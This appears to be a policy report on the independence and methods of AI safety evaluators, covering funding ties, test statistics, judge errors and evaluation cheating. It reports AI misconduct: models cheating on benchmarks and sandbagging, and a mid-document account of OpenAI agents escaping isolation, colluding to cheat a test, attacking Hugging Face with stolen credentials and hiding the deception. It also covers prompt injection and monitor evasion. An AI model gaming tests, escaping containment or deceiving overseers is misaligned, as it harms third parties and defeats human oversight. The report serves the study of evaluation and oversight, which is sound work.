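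The usual defence of such ties is that hardly anyone else can do the work. Curi reported that AI companies and safety officials say their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a strong argument for embedded work, because someone who has run reinforcement learning at a developer knows which records should exist and so notices when one is missing. Outsiders such as the defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients, but that doesn't require knowing how a developer trains its largest models. A former Trump adviser proposed bringing in John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, which suggests that there are few skilled outsiders to choose from.

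Good access to a developer also creates new ties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) criticises even the best current assessments for not drawing extensively on non-public information, as audits in older industries do. An evaluator that gets such information will probably spend months alongside the developer's staff, so a ban on all personal ties would be hard to combine with embedded evaluation.

People who leave one developer may also go on to assess its competitors. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit described in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI has since audited Google DeepMind. A harsh report could help Brundage's old employer, while a lenient one would please the company that had let AVERI in. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*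 (2026) reports that when asked whether DeepMind had paid, Brundage said AVERI took no compensation and pointed to its policy of refusing cash from the leading AI companies and their executives. That policy does not address any loyalty he may still have to OpenAI.

### Shares held by staff and donors

Although evaluators who used to work for a developer can't give up what they know about it, they can sell their shares in it. One who kept $2 million of shares would lose $40,000 if their report delayed a release and cut the company's value by 2 per cent. Selling can be difficult while a company is private, so the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI are planning would make it easier to require evaluators to sell.

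Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from working on its evaluation. Apollo also refuses investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. But it asks them for a fair market fee, because it thinks a healthy industry has to pay its evaluators. METR and AVERI take the opposite view of fees, so evaluators disagree about what independence requires.

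METR cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Barnes wrote earlier, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

The present rule still leaves out investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. This part of the critics' case is well documented, but Anthropic did not announce how much each investor put in, and they may have sold or given away shares since.

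Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, has a similar tie. It relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded by the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. If this tie influenced Redwood at all, it might have made the investigators harder on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that funding for scrutinising AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

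The effect on any single report is probably small. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares, gives away 5 per cent of their value each year, and sends 2 per cent of that to one evaluator. The evaluator gets $1 million a year. If it published a report so damaging that the shares fell by a fifth, it would lose $200,000 a year. The donor could also stop giving altogether, which is a bigger threat. METR reduces that threat by having many supporters, including foundations such as Packard and Pew with no obvious stake in the outcome.

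METR has answered its critics by saying that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answer covers developers' money but not investors who give as private donors. But the published criticism is about who METR's people and donors are, and neither Curi nor The Straits Times cites a case in which these ties changed a METR finding.

### A marriage and a board seat

One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on releasing new OpenAI models, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

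An investigator might go easy on a company that is about to give their spouse a powerful position. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation had ended, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI and Christiano were already discussing the appointment. The reply also doesn't apply to later work. METR agreed in November to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the committee that decides on releases has an obvious interest in the result. METR could deal with this by keeping the investigator off its OpenAI work.

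It isn't clear which way this tie would bias a finding. When Christiano joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who shared that view might judge OpenAI more harshly than someone with no tie to it would.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan sells red-teaming to developers and also sells software that blocks attacks. Developers like good test results, but bad ones may give everyone else a reason to buy the software. If Gray Swan tested a model protected by this software, it would also be judging its own product.

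In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated at a rate of 62.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attackers got through to it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and to an open model from Nvidia, which did worst, 94.3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan was developing 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, so it was evidently willing to publish bad news about a partner.

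A firm could also favour a customer less visibly, through its choice of scoring rule. Suppose one model gives in to 10 per cent of attacks on the first attempt and to no more after that, while another gives in to 5 per cent on the first attempt and 40 per cent by the fifteenth. The second model ranks higher after one attempt, but the first ranks higher after 15. Either rule is defensible, but a firm that had already seen the results could choose the one that ranked its best customer's model higher. It could avoid suspicion of this by publishing its scoring rules before running the tests. Arena has the same difficulty, since it sells private evaluations to developers whose models it ranks in public.

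Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI that doesn't involve sales. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, leads the OpenAI committee that Christiano joined, which has the final say on whether OpenAI can release its models. Gray Swan has published a ranking with an OpenAI model in first place, and a bad result would have reflected on Kolter's committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but that doesn't address Kolter's two roles. The best reassurance would come from someone unconnected with either company rerunning the cheating scenarios.

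### Goodfire's work at OpenAI

Goodfire is one of the four organisations that OpenAI calls independent assessors, but much of its job is to help OpenAI correct faults in training. If Goodfire later assessed whether one of those training runs had been safe, it would be judging its own repairs. That would be acceptable in ordinary contract work, but according to ITPro, OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments, including Goodfire's, support its promise under the White House accord to have its safety controls independently assessed.

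OpenAI also tried to buy Goodfire. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand its security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI executive suggested a price of more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. At that price, an employee's shares worth $1 million in February would have been worth more than $4 million. People who stand to gain that much might hesitate to offend the bidder, even if nobody tells them to be careful. Goodfire's managers decided that the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

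Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 and owns a small part of the company. At the February valuation, $1 million would buy 0.08 per cent. Anthropic probably bought at a lower valuation, but its stake must still be far too small to give it control. OpenAI has more reason to worry than the public does, since it is showing its training runs to a company in which its closest competitor holds shares.

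Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, is another possible acquisition target besides Goodfire. OpenAI has held talks to buy it, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*.

### Monitoring tools and training data

Apollo Research sells software that monitors AI agents, which could tempt it to be too harsh as an evaluator. Part of its job at OpenAI is to judge whether OpenAI would notice a model working against the company, and a firm in that position gains a sales opportunity if it finds the customer's monitoring inadequate. Apollo's published conflict rules don't forbid it to sell software to a developer it evaluates.

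Selling training data to developers can also compromise an evaluator. Suppose a firm writes a private test of legal reasoning, then sells a developer 10,000 practice questions written by the same lawyers. The developer's score will rise even if nobody leaks a test question, because the model has learned how those lawyers think. Scale AI sold both data and tests before Meta bought almost half of it, so it had this problem even when no developer owned a large stake.

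### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed tie concerned FrontierMath, a mathematics test released in November 2024 by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Its original problems could take specialists hours or days, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 per cent. Epoch did not acknowledge in its paper that OpenAI had supported the project until after that announcement.

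OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them, and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this, and said so in January 2025. Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing another 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

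A developer can benefit from owning a test without training on the answers. If it has ten versions of a model that each solve half the problems on average, the best of them will usually score about 58 on a 100-problem test by chance alone. A developer that can run the test privately can pick that version and announce its score. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but readers in December 2024 didn't know they had a reason to ask whether it had.

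Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's December score was wrong, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computation and a different set of problems. Epoch did publish a result that embarrassed its funder. The lasting damage came from the secrecy, which made people doubt a test that was probably sound.

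### Working for the institute and the developer

Safety institutes and AI developers often need the same specialists, although the institute wants a hard test and the developer wants to pass it. Gray Swan works for developers and also ran a month-long contest with AISI in the spring of 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). SecureBio writes private biology tests for the European Commission and reviews Anthropic's work on biological weapons. METR has received funding from AISI and advises the EU AI Office, while its staff work inside two of the developers that the office supervises.

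Such a firm could spoil a test without meaning to. Suppose it helps an institute write 200 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and then advises a developer whose model refuses 80 per cent of requests like these. Because the firm's staff remember what they wrote, their advice could lead the developer to train the model on the subjects of half the requests. If the model learns to refuse all of those, its score rises to 90 per cent, even though it has become no better at refusing anything else.

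An evaluator that works for both an institute and a developer might, perhaps unconsciously, steer the institute towards risks that the developer already handles well. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A developer may also say less to an evaluator that advises its regulator, which can make the developer's systems harder to evaluate.

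A government that refused to hire evaluators who also work for AI developers would rule out most of the people who know how advanced models fail. METR at least names its public funders and the developers it works with on the same web page, so either side can object to the other relationship.

### The open letter of September 2026

In a public letter signed on 18 September, the day of the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers asked for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times. The table shows how the letter's minimum conditions on ownership, other business and payment apply to the ties above.

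| Tie | Case | Does the letter's minimum forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff from a developer | METR and Anthropic | No |
| Marriage to a developer's board member | METR and OpenAI | No |
| Donors who invested in a developer | METR, Redwood and Anthropic | No |
| A developer's small shareholding | Anthropic's stake in Goodfire | Unclear |
| A possible takeover | OpenAI's interest in Goodfire | Not before the sale |
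| A shared leader | Kolter at Gray Swan and OpenAI | Unclear |
| Other sales to the developer | Gray Swan's products | Yes, if "significant" |

The letter is mainly about organisations, so it does little to address the personal ties that METR's critics complain of. Its condition on other business is hardest for start-ups to meet. Unlike non-profits with generous donors, many start-ups need to sell software or data as well as tests, and the leading developers are among the most obvious customers. To meet the condition, a start-up could stop selling these products to the developers it evaluates, or stop evaluating the developers that buy them.

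### Recusal, waiting periods, separate teams and disclosure

Evaluators can manage some of the ties that the letter allows. The simplest method is *recusal*, which means keeping a person with a conflict out of the work concerned. It suits conflicts such as a marriage or a shareholding, but it can leave a small firm short of staff. If three of a firm's nine testers held shares in a developer, only six could work on that developer's models. Recusal fails when the whole firm has the conflict. Kolter could stay away from Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's models, but the people running them would still work for a company that he helped to found.

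A *cooling-off period* makes people wait, perhaps for a year, before they assess a former employer or join a company they have assessed. This makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator with an immediate job. But friendships and shares can easily last longer than a year, and the evaluator's knowledge of the developer's systems may become outdated during the wait. Under a one-year rule, the Anthropic employee who joined METR in 2026 could not have assessed Anthropic until 2027, when much of what they knew would be out of date. A large firm can give such a person other work in the meantime, but a start-up may have hired them for that knowledge.

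The usual way to manage the conflict when a firm serves both an institute and a developer is to use separate teams. One team writes the test, the other advises the developer, and neither can open the other's files. This can keep the test questions from leaking, but both teams' fees still go to the same owners, and the chief executive knows which client pays more. A firm with only one virologist also can't split its virology work between two teams.

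Public disclosure takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented most of the anger over FrontierMath if Epoch had been free to disclose OpenAI's role at the start. But a reader who learns that an investigator's spouse sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation can't tell how much the tie might have biased the report, or in which direction. At universities, someone other than the researcher makes that judgment. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, researchers report certain financial interests to the university, which decides whether they create a conflict. A conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, and researchers can often keep the interest and do the work, but the university can require them to give up one or the other. An AI evaluator that discloses a tie to the public usually decides for itself whether the tie is a conflict and what to do about it.

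## How can anyone tell a good evaluation from a bad one?

When an evaluator finds no serious problems, a customer or a minister can't tell from the report whether the model is safe or the test was weak. A report of serious problems is easier to check, because the evaluator can show the attack that worked and someone else can try it.

Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious flaw. A careful evaluator catches 18 of them and passes the other 82 models, 2 of which are flawed. A careless evaluator catches only 4 and passes 96, of which 16 are flawed. A model that passes the careful evaluator's tests therefore has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A model that passes the careless evaluator's tests could get an identically worded report, but its chance of a serious flaw is 17 per cent, hardly better than the 20 per cent before any testing.

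### How shallow testing can drive out careful work

The economist George Akerlof described such markets in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as an example. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave, the average gets worse and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a careful AI evaluation costs $400,000 and is worth $600,000 to a bank, while a shallow one costs $50,000 and is worth $100,000. If half the evaluators are careful and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most $350,000, the average value of an evaluation. A careful firm would lose $50,000 at that price, so it switches to shallow evaluations or stops bidding. The bank eventually realises that firms are offering only shallow evaluations and pays no more than $100,000. The bank and the careful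 firm would both have gained from a deal at $500,000, but the firm couldn't prove that its work was careful.

Some of Gujarat's careful pollution auditors left the market in a similar way. The factories there mostly wanted a pass, which is worse than Akerlof's case, where buyers would pay for quality if they could see it. Nobody has measured the effect in AI evaluation. It is probably weaker at the top of the market, where donors pay for much of the careful work and a handful of expert customers know the evaluators personally. Those advantages don't extend to a business buying its first chatbot test.

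### Weak elicitation

An evaluator that stops a model too early will underestimate it. Testers usually limit how many *tokens* (fragments of words) an agent may read and write on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how much this limit matters in cyber tests. It estimated each model's *time horizon*, defined here as how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

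Even a small firm can afford larger token limits. UK AISI worked with the start-up Irregular on the earlier study described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

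Giving a model more tokens doesn't always raise its score. In the institutes' third joint exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two open models solved almost no extra tasks when the token limit doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million. An evaluator therefore has to try several limits and show that the score had stopped rising. If it was still rising at the highest limit, the reported score is only a minimum.

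### Too few trials

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on another. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task about claiming expenses and 0.10 on its third. A tester who ran the task only once could have come away with a very different view of the model's ability depending on which run they saw.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs. They ran each combination of model, software and settings ten times. For each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026)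 cites their estimate that a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point one.

The number of attempts also affects what a score means. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. The last figure is the most relevant to a company that needs a model to program reliably.

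### What 300 clean trials can show

Red-teamers often report that a model refused every dangerous request they tried. If the model fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
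- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

After 300 clean trials the bound is therefore about 1 per cent. A model that gives in to one dangerous request in every 100 would still produce 300 clean trials about 5 per cent of the time, so the test can't show that the true rate is below 1 per cent. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests a month would give in to 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

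Even this is too optimistic, because the trials are rarely independent. A tester who needs 300 requests will often write ten and reword each of them 30 times. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others, so the later versions add little information. If the model treated all 30 versions of each request alike, the tester would have only ten independent trials, and the bound would be about 26 per cent.

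Most cases lie in between. Statisticians estimate that *n* clustered trials are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *m* is the number of trials in each group, and *ρ*, the *intraclass correlation*, runs from 0 if results within a group are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With 30 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is about 15 per cent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same correlation to measure how consistently agents perform when they repeat a question. If the model never failed, the results don't vary, so a tester can't calculate *ρ* from them and has to use a figure from similar tests in which the model sometimes failed.

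The calculation also covers only the kinds of request in the test. Attackers look for a request that works and then reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random.

### Faulty scoring

Long answers and agents' actions are slow for people to mark, so evaluators often have a second model do it. In the third joint exercise, two judge models marked whether agents had handled fraud and sensitive information safely. UK AISI reported that one disagreed with human markers about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent. For most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Errors in one direction don't cancel out, so marking more answers with the same judge would only make a misleading score look more precise.

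The test itself may also be broken. In the cyber part of the exercise, agents ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were.

Cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden files, has the opposite effect. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR was estimating the length of software task that the model completes half the time:

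| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR said none of them was a robust measurement. A less careful evaluator could have published only one estimate.

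Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined tried to cheat on some cyber tests, and that when asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating, but it treats the monitor's counts as minimums and has people review the records behind every capability result it publishes.

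### Memorised questions

A model may have seen a public test during training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers looked for signs of this. They gave models the description of a software fault, but none of the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The highest accuracy was 76 per cent on projects in the SWE-bench tests and 53 per cent on other projects. The difference suggests that models remembered some of the benchmark, though files in well-known projects may also be easier to guess.

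An evaluator that has to use a public test can write new questions of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model gets 80 per cent of the old questions right and 65 per cent of the new ones, the buyer should ask whether the new questions are harder or the old ones were in the model's training data.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. It may also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). In late 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that such awareness had risen from 1–2 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it.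 A clean result may therefore depend partly on how obvious the test was.

These figures come from what models write in their reasoning, so they may miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an alignment test that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. To build such a test, an evaluator must know what real use looks like, and a small firm may have to get that information from the developer. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need deeper access, including to the inside of the model.

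### The wrong version

An accurate test of one version of a model can mislead buyers of another. A difference between versions may be one reason OpenAI's o3 scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath before its release and about 10 per cent afterwards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final version as well as one without safeguards, so at least uncertainty about the version didn't affect its results.

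Even the right version of a model can perform differently depending on which company runs it. Some providers compress the model to save money, and some limit how much text it can read at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to run a few questions first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty set-up, but an evaluator shouldn't keep adjusting its test until the results match the developer's scores, because the buyer may want those scores checked.

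### When institutes tested the same model

The best evidence on how much testers disagree comes from three exercises in which government institutes examined the same models together. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores:

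| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The institutes' first results on the mathematics questions differed by 6.5 points, even though the questions have definite answers. The institutes shared their code and records and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. The Singaporean score rose by 6.3 points after they addressed these differences.

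The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its prompts, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, although each had a margin of error of less than half a point. A margin of error usually covers only random variation in the questions and answers, not the effect of the tester's choices, which here was more than 20 times larger.

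*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise was the largest, and its part on fraud and leaks had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In the cyber part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office used the same starting set-up and changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, but repeated attempts often gave different results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one benchmark of 79 tasks, one model had a mix of passes and failures on 49 per cent of the tasks, and the other model on 57 per cent. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled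 off.

A higher temperature hurt one of the two models, but the institutes' publications differ on which one. The full report by Seah and colleagues names Model E, while UK AISI's summary names Model F. The full report is probably right, since it gives detailed results and uses the models' other settings to explain them. But someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it, and a tester who relied on the wrong account would adjust the wrong model.

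These institutes have large budgets, met regularly and could read one another's code. Competing firms would be less willing to share, so their results might differ by something closer to the 6.5-point gap before debugging than the 1.6-point gap afterwards. Agreement between testers who use different methods is stronger evidence than two runs of the same test. In their study of larger limits, AISI and Irregular used separate private tasks, and one counted tokens while the other counted an agent's turns, yet both found that recent models kept improving.

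### Three investigators at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, three outsiders had to analyse far more material than they could read. During a cyber test that July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the test, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. This was partly the fault of the test's design. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, so many agents could complete their tasks only by cheating.

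Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, investigated the agents' behaviour and described their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice in August, for about six days in all. They spoke in some depth to nine of the company's researchers and examined about 1,300 *transcripts*, records of what each agent did and thought. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Their final report was 91 pages long, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

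A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If each transcript had been only that long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search the material, find patterns and pick out passages to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

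The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Six days of three people's time would cost about $26,000 at the $30,000 a month assumed earlier, so the computing was worth roughly 15 times as much as the on-site labour. The computing would also equal a ninth of the yearly costs of the 12-person start-up described earlier. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This help let three people do the work of a much larger team, but they depended on the company under investigation to provide it.

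They also needed the extra visits. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the much larger set on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, they would have seen only about a fifth of the transcripts. To check the final set, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the main message board.

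METR discloses what the team couldn't do. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, so the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. Their agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and excluded how training had produced that behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. It also excluded the weeks before 26 June and everything after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI engaged other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The three investigators didn't see that report before it came out and couldn't vouch for it.

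### What AI agents add, and what they get wrong

The investigators caught their AI assistants making serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the assistants' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

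The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The assistant that summarised this did not make the deception clear. A second assistant, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first assistant might have exaggerated, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board.

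The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which it had taken part, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have. A different developer's model would have been safer, if OpenAI had been willing to let one read its transcripts. Running several copies of the same model is a weaker check, because they may all make the same mistake.

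AI agents help most when a person can easily verify what they find. An investigator can check a report of a faked command by looking at the line the agent cites, but checking a report that the other 1,200 transcripts contain none would mean reading them all. The team's search for faked commands found them in 96 transcripts but missed several other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A small team with AI agents can therefore find far more problems than it could alone, but it can't be much more confident that it has found them all.

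An evaluator can at least measure how much its agents miss. Suppose a team hides 50 known examples of cheating among the transcripts and its agents find 40, or 80 per cent. If they also find 96 real cases, the true number is probably about 120, assuming the real cases are no harder to spot than the hidden ones. AISI tested its cheating monitor in a similar way, against examples its staff had already identified.

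The three investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no one could have done the work in the time available without AI. An evaluator that uses AI agents should report how much of the agents' work people checked and how they chose what to check.

### Checks a buyer can make

A buyer can test an evaluator in much the same way. The buyer gives the evaluator several models, some with a deliberately planted flaw, and checks which flaws it finds. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, or an evaluator could score well by calling everything dangerous. Anthropic researchers ran a similar exercise for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed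 could only send the model messages and couldn't see its training data or inner workings.

UK AISI has used planted flaws to compare methods rather than firms. In December 2025, it published the results of a game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. The testers could not reliably tell models that were hiding their ability from those that were simply weak. If a well-funded institute struggles with this, a buyer should be suspicious of any start-up that promises to detect sandbagging.

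A single exercise with planted flaws gives only a rough idea of an evaluator's skill. If an evaluator finds 8 of 10 planted flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of similar flaws it would find is 44 to 97 per cent. Natural flaws may also be harder to spot than planted ones, and evaluators may make more effort when they suspect an exercise. But the method suits new firms, because a start-up with no reputation can show its skill in a week or two. Few buyers could create the flawed models themselves, so a safety institute or an accreditation body might keep a secret set and run the exercise for them.

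A repeat test by a second firm checks both the result and the evaluator. The two firms should write down their results before comparing them, so that neither can adjust its figures to match. Then they should exchange code and records, as the institutes did with the mathematics test, because knowing why results differ is more useful than knowing only that they do. If the second firm only reads the first one's transcripts, it may find cheating and scoring mistakes, but it won't learn what the model could have done with better instructions.

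Any buyer can ask about methods before paying. The French institute's advice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, is to decide first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. The buyer can then ask the evaluator how it deals with the main sources of error:

| Question for the evaluator | Worrying answer |
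|---|---|
| Which version did you test? | An earlier one, with no comparison to the released model |
| Did the score stop rising as you allowed more tokens? | We used only one limit |
| How many times did you run each task? | Once |
| How often does your automated judge agree with people? | We haven't checked |
| Could the model have seen the questions? | They are public, and we wrote no new ones |
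| Did the model seem to know it was in a test? | Nobody read the transcripts |

A careful evaluator may withhold some details. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but accepts that evaluators should keep back dangerous material and test questions that developers could train on. An evaluator can answer all six questions without revealing either.

Past work is the easiest evidence to consult. METR keeps a public list of its evaluations and reviews going back to 2023, which shows buyers how it handles awkward results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it published three conflicting estimates and told readers not to rely on any of them. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. If an evaluator has never published an inconclusive result, it has probably left something out, though it may just have been very lucky.

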